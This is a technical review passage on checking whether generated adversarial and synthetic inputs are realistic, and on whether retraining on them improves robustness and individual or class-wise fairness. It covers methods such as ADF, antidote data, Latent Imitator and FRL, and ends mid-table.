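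A discriminator is a separate classifier that learns to tell real records from artificial ones. *An Energy-Driven Framework for Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation* trains one for tabular data. If p(x) is the discriminator's score for "real", the plausibility penalty is 1 − p(x). Some of the artificial records combine values drawn independently for each column, so a 19-year-old might be given 25 years of employment. The discriminator can therefore learn to reject impossible combinations that a range check would miss. But it may not penalize a fault that never occurs in the artificial records it was trained on, and according to the same paper, the meaning of the score depends on how those records were made.

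Since the measures fail in different ways, combining them can help. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) compared 13 ways of measuring how a generated image differs from its original, some using pixels and others using features from a neural network. Both types helped predict whether an image was valid, and most measures added information that the others lacked. Bensalem and colleagues describe a testing method that combines a generative model of features with a measure of how good an image looks to people.

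### Tests of meaning for text

An attack on a text classifier replaces words, so a developer needs to know whether the new sentence still means the same as the original. One approach converts both sentences to vectors with a language model and computes their cosine similarity. This can be high even when one small word reverses the meaning, as in "the bank approved the loan" and "the bank never approved the loan." Another approach uses a model trained to judge entailment, which is whether one sentence follows from another. If each follows from the other, they mean about the same. A developer can also ask a large language model whether the two sentences have the same meaning.

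There is little evidence on how these tests compare with human judgement on adversarial text, and the closest study is about grammar. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined benchmarks made of sentence pairs, with one sentence in each pair labelled acceptable, and tested whether language models could find the pairs whose labels native speakers reject. On BLiMP, an English benchmark, six of seven model-based validators did worse than a single human judge, and the best had an F-measure of only 0.254. On a French benchmark, the best validator, a panel of three model votes, scored 0.366 and matched one human judge but not a group of three.

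Validators that had to choose between the two sentences almost always agreed with the benchmark's label. If the same bias affects judgements of meaning, a language model would tend to approve an adversarial sentence that carries its source's label, even when the attack had changed the sentence's meaning.

### Do people agree with the scores?

In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) compared automatic scores with the judgements of 220 people. They called an image valid if a person could confidently give it one of the task's labels. Validity differs slightly from being on-distribution, because an edited photograph of a dog might look unrealistic and still be valid.

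Riccio and Tonella ran five test generators on MNIST, SVHN and ImageNet, a large set of photographs. Two people judged each image, and images on which the judges disagreed were dropped. The automatic scores came from Dola and colleagues' method and from SelfOracle, another VAE-based method. SelfOracle needs no second dataset. It fits a statistical curve to the VAE's reconstruction errors on the training data and sets the threshold to give a chosen rate of false alarms.

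Overall, the two methods agreed with people 78% of the time, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. But on MNIST and SVHN, a validator that accepted every image would have agreed with people more often than either method did. On MNIST, the assessors agreed about 478 images and found 459 valid and 19 invalid. Dola and colleagues' method rejected 138 of the valid images and SelfOracle rejected 60, and neither rejected any of the invalid ones. Accepting everything would have been right 96% of the time, compared with about 67% for Dola and colleagues' method and 83% for SelfOracle. On SVHN, it would have been right 81% of the time, compared with 70% and 76%. On ImageNet, both methods accepted everything.

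The comparison is somewhat unfair because most of the images were valid and the assessors disagreed about roughly a quarter of those from SVHN. Even so, filtering with these scores did not remove bad examples while keeping good ones.

DeepJanus, one of the generators, redraws digits as outlines. People agreed on whether 76 of its redrawn SVHN images showed house numbers, and they recognised house numbers in 46 of them. Together, the two automatic methods accepted only one of the 76, which people had judged invalid. On ImageNet, the generator Sinvad made images out of realistic textures that formed no recognisable object. People agreed on ten of these images and rejected four, but both methods accepted all ten. The VAEs had evidently learned typical textures and backgrounds, whereas people looked for an object.

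Some researchers now use vision-language models, which accept both images and text, to judge realism. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) used three of these models. Agreement between them, measured by kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.37 to 0.69. The study had no human assessors. It notes that people also make mistakes, and presents its scores mainly as a way to rank methods.

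All these studies use images, and almost anyone can say whether a digit is legible. Judging whether a loan record could belong to a real applicant takes knowledge of jobs, families and credit that an assessor recruited online may not have.

### Filtering and weighting

Once every candidate has a score, the developer can filter the candidates or weight them. Both fit into the loss for static augmentation if each adversarial example receives a weight w:

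(sum over T of L(θ, x, y)) + (sum over A of w(s(x′)) · L(θ, x′, y′))

Here A is the set of candidates and y′ is the label given to x′. Filtering with a similarity threshold σ is the special case where w = 1 when s(x′) is above σ and w = 0 otherwise. Plain augmentation sets w = 1 for every candidate.

In this invented example, three candidates have scores of 0.95, 0.88 and 0.72, and the threshold is σ = 0.85. The model's current losses on them are 0.4, 0.9 and 2.0. The table gives each candidate's weight and, after the arrow, its contribution to the loss.

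| Score | Loss | Threshold | w = s | w = s¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.4 | 1 → 0.40 | 0.95 → 0.38 | 0.60 → 0.24 |
| 0.88 | 0.9 | 1 → 0.90 | 0.88 → 0.79 | 0.28 → 0.25 |
| 0.72 | 2.0 | 0 → 0 | 0.72 → 1.44 | 0.04 → 0.07 |
| Total | | 1.30 | 2.61 | 0.57 |

The threshold removes the third candidate. Using the score itself as the weight barely reduces that candidate's influence, and it supplies 55% of the adversarial loss because the model's loss on it is the highest. Raising the score to the tenth power cuts its share to 13%, but also reduces the total weight, so adversarial examples in general have less influence on retraining. A fair comparison would rescale the weights to the same sum.

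A threshold lets developers inspect exactly which examples they are training on, but its cut-off is sharp. A candidate scoring 0.851 counts fully while one scoring 0.849 is discarded, although no score described above is accurate to the third decimal place. Raising σ from 0.85 to 0.90 in the example would discard half of the candidates it keeps. Weighting avoids the cut-off but requires developers to choose a curve, and the example shows how much that choice matters.

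Filtering can also change the mix of classes. If approved applicants form a dense group and refused applicants a scattered one, a resemblance filter will keep more approvals. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) separates the effect of giving a rare class more weight from the effect of synthetic examples differing from real ones. It isolates the first by comparing the original training objective with one in which the extra examples come from the true distribution, and the second by replacing those extra examples with synthetic ones. A test of a resemblance filter needs a similar control, such as a random selection with the same number of examples from each class as the filter keeps.

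### Continuous weighting by resemblance

Few methods appear to weight adversarial examples continuously by how closely they resemble the training data. The closest recent work weights ordinary synthetic data instead.

*RAG-VisualRec* (2025) does this for synthetic film descriptions in a recommendation system. It first applies a filter. It then trains a logistic classifier to tell human-written descriptions from the synthetic ones that passed, and weights each synthetic description by an estimate of the density ratio:

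r(x) ∝ P(human | x) / P(synthetic | x)

If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both kinds of description, one with a 0.8 probability of being human-written gets a weight of 4, and one with a 0.2 probability gets 0.25. A probability of 0.999 would give a weight of 999, and a handful of such examples could dominate training, so the method limits the weights to a fixed range.

*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) weights original and synthetic examples by their resemblance to the data the model will face later, rather than to its training data. This comparison would be more useful for a lender that has just begun to advertise to students, provided it has some student applications to compare with. The method also lowers the weight of redundant examples in crowded regions, whereas a simple resemblance score would raise it.

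Weighting examples is well established in adversarial training, but for purposes other than favouring resemblance to the training data. *Are Adversarial Examples Created Equal?* (2020) learns a weight representing the density of the attacker's examples divided by the density of clean data. This emphasises inputs an attacker is likely to use, which may be the ones that least resemble the training data. *Probabilistic Margins for Instance Reweighting in Adversarial Training* (2021) gives more weight to data near the decision boundary, and *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) bases its weights on how vulnerable each original example is.

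### Searching for plausible examples

A developer can generate fewer unusable candidates by making plausibility part of the search. Dola and colleagues did so by adding the VAE's score to DeepXplore's objective:

objective = (DeepXplore's objective) + λ · (VAE score)

The program follows the gradient of this sum, and λ sets the weight of plausibility. From the same starting images, the number of accepted tests rose from 36 to 191 over four MNIST classifiers and from 85 to 141 over four SVHN classifiers. The average time to find one fell from 4.7 minutes to 1.7. However, the VAE that guided the search also determined which images were accepted, and no one checked them independently. A search like this will exploit any mistakes in the VAE as readily as those in the classifier.

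In latent search, a generator G turns a latent vector z into an image, and the search varies z, rather than editing pixels directly, until the classifier mislabels G(z). If G produced only realistic images, every candidate would be plausible without a filter.

Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, tested this with three types of generator: VAEs, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. GANs learn to make images that a second network can't tell from real ones, and diffusion models build an image by removing noise step by step.

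1. It generated starting images and kept those that the classifier labelled as intended.
2. It made variants of each latent vector by adding random noise, z′ = z + e · δ, where e is drawn from a normal distribution and δ is the step size. It also combined parts of different vectors.
3. It limited each value to the range seen in a sample of the generator's latent vectors.
4. It ranked the variants by the classifier's confidence in the intended class minus its highest confidence in any other class. A negative result meant a misclassification.
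5. It kept the lowest-ranked variants and repeated the process up to 250 times, increasing δ whenever it made no progress.

Maryam and colleagues then asked 364 people about the misclassified images, with two people judging each one. The table gives the results for GANs and diffusion models with the larger of two starting step sizes.

| Dataset | Generator | Misclassified | Valid | Valid with intended label |
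|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 |
| MNIST | Diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 |
| SVHN | GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 |
| SVHN | Diffusion | 95 | 22 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 |
| ImageNet, pizza | GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 |
| ImageNet, pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 |

The search nearly always found a misclassified image, but fewer than half of those on SVHN were judged valid by both assessors. Diffusion models did very well on pizza images but badly on digits. They took about a second per MNIST image, compared with under a millisecond for the GAN. Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that the larger step made the images worse, which they attribute partly to the limits on the latent values.

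A developer can also pull latent vectors towards the average, a technique called truncation. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, applied

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

where w is the latent vector, w̄ the average one, and ψ a number from 0 to 1. (Here w is a vector, not a training weight.) With ψ = 1 nothing changes, while smaller values give safer and more uniform images. On MNIST, people accepted 11 of 25 images without truncation and 20 of 25 at ψ = 0.6. Over the same range, a measure of how much the accepted images differed from one another fell from 0.194 to 0.152. At ψ = 0.5 people accepted only 17, so stronger truncation did not keep improving the images. With 25 images per setting, the exact best value of ψ is uncertain, but the loss of variety is what the formula would lead one to expect.

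Variety matters because examples that are realistic individually can still form an unrealistic collection. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) found that generators of handwritten digits, celebrity faces and gut-bacteria profiles all produced biased distributions, even when individual samples looked realistic. For example, a generator might produce convincing loan applicants but hardly any over 60. Scores computed on one example at a time cannot detect this problem.

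### Inherited labels and ensemble votes

None of the methods so far determines which label y′ the new example should carry. The simplest option is to keep the label of the example it came from, which requires no extra model and is usually right when the change is tiny. Riccio and Tonella's assessors judged that 99% of DLFuzz's valid MNIST images still showed the original digit.

Latent search often produces valid images that no longer match their original label. People found 90% of Sinvad's SVHN images valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed the original digit, a 5. Across all five generators, an average of 38% of the valid SVHN images kept their label. When the digit has changed, the classifier may have been right to change its answer. Like the "5" that becomes a "6" while staying on the manifold, these images can pass a resemblance filter with the wrong label.

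An ensemble vote replaces the inherited label with the majority answer of several models:

y′ = the class k for which the most models m give fₘ(x′) = k

DeepXplore finds errors without human labels by running several networks trained on the same dataset and treating a disagreement between them as a sign that at least one is wrong. Using the majority answer as a training label requires the stronger assumption that most of the networks are right.

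A majority vote among models is safer when the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of five models mislabels a candidate with probability 0.2. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If they all fail on the same inputs, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, no better than a single model. Models trained on the same data tend towards the second case. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that adversarial changes exploit real patterns in the data, other networks will have learned many of the same patterns, and the attack will mislead them too.

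A vote can show how uncertain a label is. If four models say "cat" and one says "dog", the developer can train on probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 instead of a single label, which answers Dong and colleagues' objection that a single label hides real ambiguity. The developer can also discard candidates on which the models disagree, although those may be the most useful ones for training. But a vote cannot replace a check on validity. Riccio and Tonella point out that an animal classifier will name an animal even when the picture shows a car, and adding more such classifiers does not fix this.

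Whether retraining improves individual fairness can depend on how the new examples are labeled. Suppose a lender trains three models on records that reflect past discrimination, then uses their majority vote to label a woman's altered record and a counterpart that differs only in sex. If two models label the woman's record "refuse" and all three label the man's "approve", the new training data contains the discrimination the lender wants to remove. Giving both records the label of the same source record would make them agree, but an unfair decision in the source would pass to both. A single vote over the set of similar counterparts would also give them all the same label, but that label could be wrong if most of the models have learned to refuse one group.

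## Does retraining on unfair examples improve fairness?

Methods that retrain a model on unfairly treated records differ in how realistic those records have to be. The Adversarial Discrimination Finder (ADF), the method of Zhang and colleagues, requires only that each value stay within its column's permitted range. Two later methods, antidote data and Latent Imitator, try to generate realistic records. All three made models fairer by their own measures, but the measures differ, and it is hard to tell how much the realism of the records contributed to the improvement.

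### How does ADF search for discriminatory instances?

ADF first looks for varied discriminatory instances across the data (the global phase) and then generates many close variants of each one (the local phase). The global phase starts with a record x from the training data:

1. ADF tries every alternative sensitive value in x. If one of them changes the prediction, x is already a discriminatory instance, and ADF moves on to the next record.
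2. Otherwise, it picks the similar counterpart x′ whose output differs most from that of x.
3. It computes the gradient of the loss at both records. Where the two gradients have the same sign in a non-sensitive column, it moves both records one unit in that direction.
4. It moves any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest edge and checks again, for up to ten rounds.

ADF uses the gradients at both x and x′ to search for a place where only one of them crosses the decision boundary. An ordinary attack would follow the gradient at x alone, and because x and x′ usually lie close together, both might cross and receive the same new label. On text, ADF found about a fifth more discriminatory comments than ordinary attacks did.

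In one example from the Census Income data, changing a person's sex did not affect the prediction at first, but did after one round of ADF's search. That round raised weekly working hours from 40 to 41 and changed several other columns by one. The person's native country was missing, which the dataset codes as 100. ADF lowered this to 99, and the range check then reduced it to 39, the highest country code. The search's rules therefore allowed it to turn a missing value into a particular country.

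In the local phase, ADF takes a discriminatory instance and moves one non-sensitive column one unit up or down. It picks the column at random but, in contrast to the earlier phase, favours those with small gradients. Because the prediction hardly depends on such a column, the record and its counterpart will probably keep their different labels. In the census example, working hours had a 61% chance of being picked, and moving them back to 40 produced another discriminatory instance.

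With age as the sensitive attribute, ADF's global phase found 658 discriminatory instances in the census data. The two phases together produced 256,980, about 390 times as many, so most of the set consists of small variations on a few hundred records.

Zhang and colleagues compared ADF with two earlier methods. AEQUITAS starts from random records and changes their columns, using the same probabilities for every record. Symbolic Generation (SG) fits a decision tree to the model's behaviour around a record and uses a constraint solver to find values that lead down other branches. ADF found about 25 times as many discriminatory instances as AEQUITAS and, in 500 seconds, about 6.5 times as many as SG. Zhang and colleagues wrote their own version of SG because its code was not public.

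### How much does retraining with ADF help?

Zhang and colleagues retrained the model on the original data plus a random 5% of the discriminatory instances, and averaged the results over five such draws. According to *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025), this procedure relabels the new examples by majority vote, so the new labels may repeat a bias that most of the voting models share.

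To measure fairness on tabular data, they generated many random records and calculated the percentage that were discriminatory. The table gives this percentage before and after retraining on each method's examples.

| Data and sensitive attribute | Before | ADF | SG | AEQUITAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 10.88 | 2.26 | 2.41 | 4.03 |
| Census, race | 9.75 | 6.15 | 6.89 | 7.05 |
| Census, sex | 3.14 | 1.65 | 1.90 | 2.33 |
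| Bank marketing, age | 4.60 | 1.19 | 2.04 | 1.68 |
| German credit, age | 27.93 | 12.05 | 13.19 | 13.91 |
| German credit, sex | 7.68 | 3.93 | 4.66 | 4.58 |
| Average reduction | | 57.2% | 49.1% | 45.1% |

ADF had the best result in every row, but part of its advantage may come from supplying more examples. In the main comparison on census data with age as the sensitive attribute, AEQUITAS found 6,045 discriminatory instances and ADF found 256,980. If the 5% samples came from these sets, AEQUITAS contributed about 300 new examples and ADF about 12,800. Retraining reduced the discriminatory percentage by 63% with AEQUITAS and 79% with ADF, so a few hundred examples would have been enough for most of the reduction.

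The metric also gives a lot of weight to unrealistic records, because it samples at random from every possible combination of attributes. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) counts between 9.2 million and about 4 × 10¹⁵ possible records in the datasets it uses, and few of them match a real person. A 57.2% reduction over random records might therefore mean a larger or smaller reduction for real applicants. Zhang and colleagues also don't report accuracy for their retraining results, so it's unclear whether the gain in fairness made the models less accurate.

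ADF modifies text by replacing words with similar ones. Zhang and colleagues tested it on classifiers that label online comments as toxic or not, with country, ethnicity, race and religion as the sensitive attributes. ADF replaced about three words per comment on average, but the replacements did not always preserve the meaning. In one example with ethnicity as the sensitive attribute, ADF treated "Jews" as an ordinary word and replaced it with "Gypsies".

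Random text is mostly meaningless, so they measured fairness on discriminatory comments that ADF itself generated from the test data, about 156,000 for each combination of dataset, model and attribute. After retraining, the model stopped treating an average of 60.2% of these comments differently when the sensitive word changed. The average was 61.0% for certified training, which minimises a calculated upper limit on the loss under any permitted change.

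The better method differed between the two types of recurrent network. For LSTM models, retraining fixed an average of 66% of the test comments and certified training 58%. For GRU models, retraining fixed an average of 55% and certified training 64%.

Since ADF generated both the training and the test comments, a model could do well by learning to handle ADF's particular changes. In two cases, Zhang and colleagues also retrained models on examples from three related attacks and tested them on ADF's comments. Five of the six results were slightly better than those from ADF's own examples, so the gain doesn't depend on using the same generator for training and testing. However, all these attacks use gradients to replace words. The test comments were also ones the original model treated unfairly, so they can't show whether retraining made the model unfair on other comments.

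### Distributionally robust training and antidote data

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model to do well on the worst distribution in a permitted set, instead of only on average over its training data. For individual fairness, the permitted changes mainly alter sensitive information. A typical objective is

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where S contains those changes. This resembles online adversarial training, but with a different threat model. SenSR, one such method, trains a logistic classifier to predict the sensitive attribute and then perturbs records along the directions that the classifier relies on. SenSeI adds penalties on the distances between the original and perturbed inputs and between their predictions. LCIFR uses logical rules to define the permitted changes.

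Li, Xia and Liu (2023), in *Learning Antidote Data to Individual Unfairness*, argue that changing the sex or age in a record can push it off the data manifold. This is a larger change than ordinary robust training makes, and other columns may depend on the one changed. For example, changing only the age could produce a ten-year-old with a doctorate. If the method also treats categories as continuous numbers, it can create someone with half a bachelor's degree and half a doctorate. They expect training on such records to reduce accuracy.

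Instead, they generate "antidote data", which are plausible records comparable to the originals. Two records are comparable if they have the same true label, differ in at most a set number of categorical columns and differ by no more than a set amount in any numerical column. Their sensitive attributes can take any values. For example, a man and a woman who both repaid their loans might be comparable if their incomes are close and the only other difference is their type of housing. A similar counterpart would need exactly the same income and type of housing.

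This definition lets Li, Xia and Liu test fairness on pairs of real people. But if past discrimination gave a woman and a man with similar qualifications opposite labels, the definition excludes that pair from the comparison.

They generate the records with a GAN:

1. The generator receives a training record, a new set of sensitive values and some random noise, and produces a new record.
2. A discriminator learns to tell generated pairs from real comparable pairs in the training data. It sees both records and the difference between them.
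3. After training, a filter discards generated records that don't meet the definition of comparability.
4. Each remaining record takes the label of its original.

Developers can add these records to the training set once, which is called static augmentation. Li, Xia and Liu also tested a version called AntiDRO. At each training step, it trains on whichever generated record comparable to x has the highest current loss. The set of generated records stays fixed, but the record it selects depends on the current model.

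They tested neural networks on the census data by measuring the average gap, in percentage points, between the predicted probabilities for comparable people. The ROC score measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, from 0 to 100.

| Method | ROC score | Gap, both labels positive | Gap, both labels negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.18 | 33.21 | 13.03 |
| Sensitive columns removed | 88.15 | 32.90 | 11.83 |
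| SenSR | 86.01 | 28.68 | 14.88 |
| SenSeI | 86.42 | 27.92 | 13.22 |
| LCIFR | 87.35 | 32.51 | 12.97 |
| Antidote data added | 87.95 | 26.05 | 10.42 |
| AntiDRO | 87.91 | 17.46 | 5.48 |

Adding antidote data reduced both gaps by at least a fifth and hardly changed the ROC score. SenSR and SenSeI reduced the first gap by less, increased the second, and lowered the ROC score by about two points. On a dataset of law students, antidote data reduced the gaps by 70% and 63% and slightly raised the ROC score.

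Removing the sensitive columns barely helped, even though a network that doesn't take sex as an input always passes the counterpart test. The remaining columns still distinguished between comparable people.

### Searching for natural examples with Latent Imitator

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, similarly criticize ADF and other search methods, which they say can produce unrealistic examples, such as a ten-year-old who receives a loan. Their method, LIMI, searches the latent space of a GAN trained on the original data. LIMI needs only the tested model's predictions and confidence scores, whereas ADF needs that model's gradients.

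LIMI samples a million latent vectors, turns them into records and asks the model to classify them. It then uses the confidently classified ones to fit a flat boundary in the latent space, w · z + b = 0, between the two predicted classes. If w has length 1, LIMI can move any vector z onto this boundary in one step:

z₀ = z − (w · z + b)w

Since the model's true boundary is rarely flat, LIMI also tries the points z₀ + λw and z₀ − λw, where λ is usually 0.3. For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8), b = −0.5 and z = (1, 1), then z is 0.9 from the boundary, so z₀ = (0.46, 0.28) and the two extra points are (0.64, 0.52) and (0.28, 0.04). LIMI turns the three points into records, changes the sensitive attribute in each and keeps the first record whose prediction changes. A very small λ would produce duplicate records, while a large one would put the extra points too far from the boundary.

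On average, LIMI found 9.42 times as many discriminatory instances as the six methods it was compared with, and it found them 8.71 times as fast. On census data with sex as the sensitive attribute, LIMI found 86,065 instances within an hour, while ADF found 11,540.

Xiao and colleagues measured naturalness on a scale from 0 to 1. Half the score depends on how closely the values in each column follow the original distribution, and half on whether pairs of columns are related as they are in the original data. LIMI scored above 0.8 on all four datasets and 19.65% higher than the other methods on average. The score applies to a whole set of records, so a high-scoring set could still contain some records that describe impossible people.

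Retraining on LIMI's examples improved four measures of fairness:

- The share of random records that were discriminatory fell by 45.67%.
- The share of discriminatory records in the original dataset fell by 32.81%.
- The gap in favourable predictions between groups, such as women and men, fell by 9.86%.
- The average of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates between groups fell by 28.38%.

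Retraining on natural examples thus produced a larger relative improvement on random records than on the original data, where one would expect naturalness to matter most. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of random-record measure when they reported a 57.2% reduction for ADF. The figure for LIMI is lower, but the two papers used different collections of datasets and models, so the difference does not show that natural examples work less well.

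### Does realism explain the improvement?

Li, Xia and Liu came closest to testing realism when they compared antidote data with random comparable records. They made the random records by altering categorical columns, shifting numerical ones and changing sensitive attributes at random, all within the limits for comparability. They retrained networks on the census data with different amounts of each.

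| Records added, relative to original data | Gap, both labels positive | ROC score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.21 | 88.18 |
| 100% random | 31.33 | 88.25 |
| 200% random | 30.16 | 88.18 |
| 300% random | 29.48 | 88.19 |
| 500% random | 27.94 | 88.08 |
| 44.5% antidote | 26.05 | 87.95 |

Antidote data reduced the gap more than random records did, although there were eleven times as many random records. This is good evidence that the choice of records matters, and it is consistent with realistic records helping. But the two sets differed in more than realism. Each antidote record has new sensitive values, while the random procedure changes an arbitrary number of sensitive columns. The antidote generator also learned from real comparable pairs, the same kind of pairs that the fairness test used.

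Li, Xia and Liu tested whether antidote data carry more realistic information than SenSeI's perturbed records. Networks trained only on antidote data classified 78.48% of real census records correctly, compared with 53.81% for networks trained on SenSeI's records and 84.64% for those trained on the original data. Antidote data therefore preserve more of the relationship between columns and labels than SenSeI's records do, but the test does not measure how much that helps fairness.

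Selecting the hardest records at each training step seems to matter at least as much for fairness as adding realistic ones. Adding antidote data reduced the gap for positive labels from 33.21 to 26.05, and AntiDRO reduced it to 17.46. If both used similar amounts of data, selecting the hardest records contributed more.

LIMI's results are harder to interpret. Xiao and colleagues attribute the improvement in fairness to how natural its examples are, but LIMI also searches near the decision boundary and finds many more examples than the other methods. A better test of naturalness would compare equal numbers of natural and unnatural examples, at similar distances from the boundary and with labels chosen in the same way. The generator can also produce bad records, a problem Maryam and colleagues found with images.

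No known study from 2025 or 2026 has run this test, though one may exist. Recent work has changed other parts of the process. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) takes all versions of a record that differ only in sensitive attributes and counts the distinct outcomes they receive. On one benchmark, its guided mitigation reduced discriminatory instances from 2,245.0 to 769.6. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) tests rule-based programs by also changing columns that depend on the sensitive one. This approach could change "wife" to "husband" along with a person's sex, so that both the original and its counterpart are realistic.

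### Does adversarial training protect every class equally?

Adversarial training can also create a different kind of unfairness. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has equal numbers of images in each class. Under a PGD attack with ε = 8/255, classifiers with ordinary training had 100% error in every class. Adversarial training reduced error much more for some classes than for others. The table gives error rates in percent for two of the hardest classes and two of the easiest.

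| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3 | 34.8 | 82.7 |
| Dog | 10.0 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| Ship | 3.5 | 6.4 | 40.8 |
| Car | 1.8 | 6.1 | 34.3 |

Cats and dogs, which were already harder to classify, lost the most clean accuracy and gained the least robustness.

Xu and colleagues explain this with two normally distributed classes, one more spread out than the other. Suppose the classes are equally common and have a single feature, with mean −2 and standard deviation 1 in the compact class and mean 2 and standard deviation 2 in the spread-out class. The best cut-off for ordinary data is about −0.34, which misclassifies 4.8% of the compact class and 12.1% of the spread-out one.

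Now suppose an attacker can move every point by up to 1. The worst attack shifts the class means to −1 and 1, which moves the best cut-off to about 0.24. On clean data, this new cut-off misclassifies 1.3% of the compact class and 18.9% of the spread-out class. Training for robustness has therefore reduced errors on the compact class, which was already easier to classify, and increased them on the spread-out class.

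### Reweighting and other remedies

Xu and colleagues' remedy, Fair Robust Learning (FRL), splits the error under attack into clean errors, which the model makes even without an attack, and boundary errors, which it makes only when attacked. FRL checks each class on separate validation data and gives more weight to classes whose errors are well above average. This reweighting reduced clean errors in the worst class but did little to reduce the worst boundary errors. Giving more weight to boundary errors on deer reduced those errors but increased clean errors on deer. FRL therefore also trains weak classes against larger changes, up to 16/255.

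*Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses DRO to choose the weights. For every batch, its method, FAAL, looks for the mixture of classes on which the model currently does worst, within a set distance of equal weights. It needs no validation data. Both FAAL and SenSR train for the worst case, but FAAL varies the weight on each class, while SenSR varies the sensitive information in each record.

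*Hard Adversarial Example Mining for Improving Robust Fairness* (Lin, Ji and colleagues, 2023) introduces HAM, a method that selects examples by difficulty. HAM drops examples that haven't fooled the model after the first few attack steps and gives more weight to the remaining examples whose outputs change most sharply between steps. The table compares the three remedies on CIFAR-10, showing percentage accuracy before and after.

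| Method | Worst class under attack | Average under attack | Average on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRL, weights and larger changes | 17.3 → 30.5 | 43.6 → 47.3 | 84.5 → 83.0 |
| HAM | 14.5 → 35.8 | 43.4 → 52.0 | 84.6 → 82.9 |
| FAAL | 24.4 → 35.7 | 52.5 → 50.8 | 86.1 → 86.2 |

The rows are not directly comparable, since the FAAL experiment used a larger network and AutoAttack, a stronger test than PGD. In that experiment, FRL raised robust accuracy on the worst class to 33.1% but lowered the average to 47.0%. FAAL took two passes through the training data, compared with 80 for FRL. When FAAL also used a stronger form of adversarial training, robust accuracy on the worst class reached 36.9% and the average stayed at 52.5%.

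All three methods narrowed the gap without closing it. They also have less effect when there are many classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracy on the worst class under AutoAttack was 1% with standard adversarial training, and these methods raised it to only 2% or 3%.

Filtering alone helped the worst class only slightly in a preliminary experiment for HAM. Lin and colleagues removed 10%, 20% or 30% of the examples on which the model was more confident after the attack than before. The worst class's error under attack fell from 85.8% to 82.8%, 85.0% and 85.2%, respectively. These small, uneven gains suggest that HAM's much larger improvement came mainly from its weighting or its different definition of an easy example.

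### Why is this different from individual fairness?

Individual fairness compares the predictions for two similar people, while class-wise robustness compares average error rates for different true labels. Suppose a lender's classifier resists attacks on 90% of applicants who will repay but only 50% of those who will default. If it ignores sex, race and age, it has no discriminatory instances despite the 40-point gap between classes. Another classifier might resist attacks on 70% of each class and still refuse a woman while approving an otherwise identical man. Giving more weight to defaulters in training would not directly correct that decision.

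Group fairness, the third kind, compares groups such as women and men, either regardless of their true labels or within each label. The three kinds can overlap. Xu and colleagues worry that a robustly trained face-recognition system might protect some ethnic groups less than others, and *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* notes that individual and group fairness can be correlated. But Xiao and colleagues point out that group averages can hide opposite biases. If a bank favours women for small loans and men for large ones, its overall approval rates for women and men could be equal even though many individual decisions depend on sex.

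An attacker can also target group fairness directly. *To Be Robust and to Be Fair* (Chai and Wang, 2023) describes an attack that raises scores in the favoured group and lowers them in the other. On a dataset of celebrity faces, a small change to the images widened the gap in true-positive rates between younger and older people from 0.03 to 0.86.

This attack on fairness partly overlaps with an ordinary attack on accuracy. Both lower the score of a disadvantaged applicant who would repay, but if the applicant is advantaged, the accuracy attack lowers the score and the fairness attack raises it. Chai and Wang prove bounds that link the two kinds of robustness, so training against one attack can help against the other. The bounds are tighter when the groups contain similar people and the model's gradients change slowly. They concern how far an attack can shift predictions, so a model could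 satisfy them and still give a woman and her male counterpart different answers even without an attack.

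## Does retraining on on-distribution failures reduce new failures?

No fairness study has isolated the effect of retraining on realistic records, but software-testing researchers have tried a similar comparison with images. Their tools alter images until a classifier mislabels them, and developers retrain the classifier on these failures. Some researchers discard failures that look unlike the training data, while others look for them. Both practices have improved accuracy in experiments, though often on test sets that favoured one practice over the other.

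### Filtering failures at the 99th percentile

Berend (2021), in *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, added an out-of-distribution detector to three testing tools: DeepXplore, DeepTest and DeepHunter. The tools work in a loop:

1. The tool takes a training image, called a seed, and applies one of eight changes to its geometry or colour.
2. The classifier labels the altered image.
3. If the label is right, the image becomes a new seed, provided that it activates the network in a new way and the detector accepts it.
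4. If the label is wrong, the image is a failure, and the detector's score decides whether to keep it.

The detector, Outlier Exposure, learns from examples of images clearly unlike the training data and gives higher scores to inputs that look less like that data. Berend set the cut-off at the 99th percentile of the training images' scores, so the filter would also reject the most unusual 1% of the training set. Because the cut-off is defined by the share of training images it rejects, an altered image that scores above it may still be usable.

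The tools look for new activity using either neuron coverage or a finer version that divides each neuron's range of activity into bands and counts the bands the tests reach. The table gives the number of failures the tools produced with and without the filter.

| Dataset | Measure | Without filter | With filter | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
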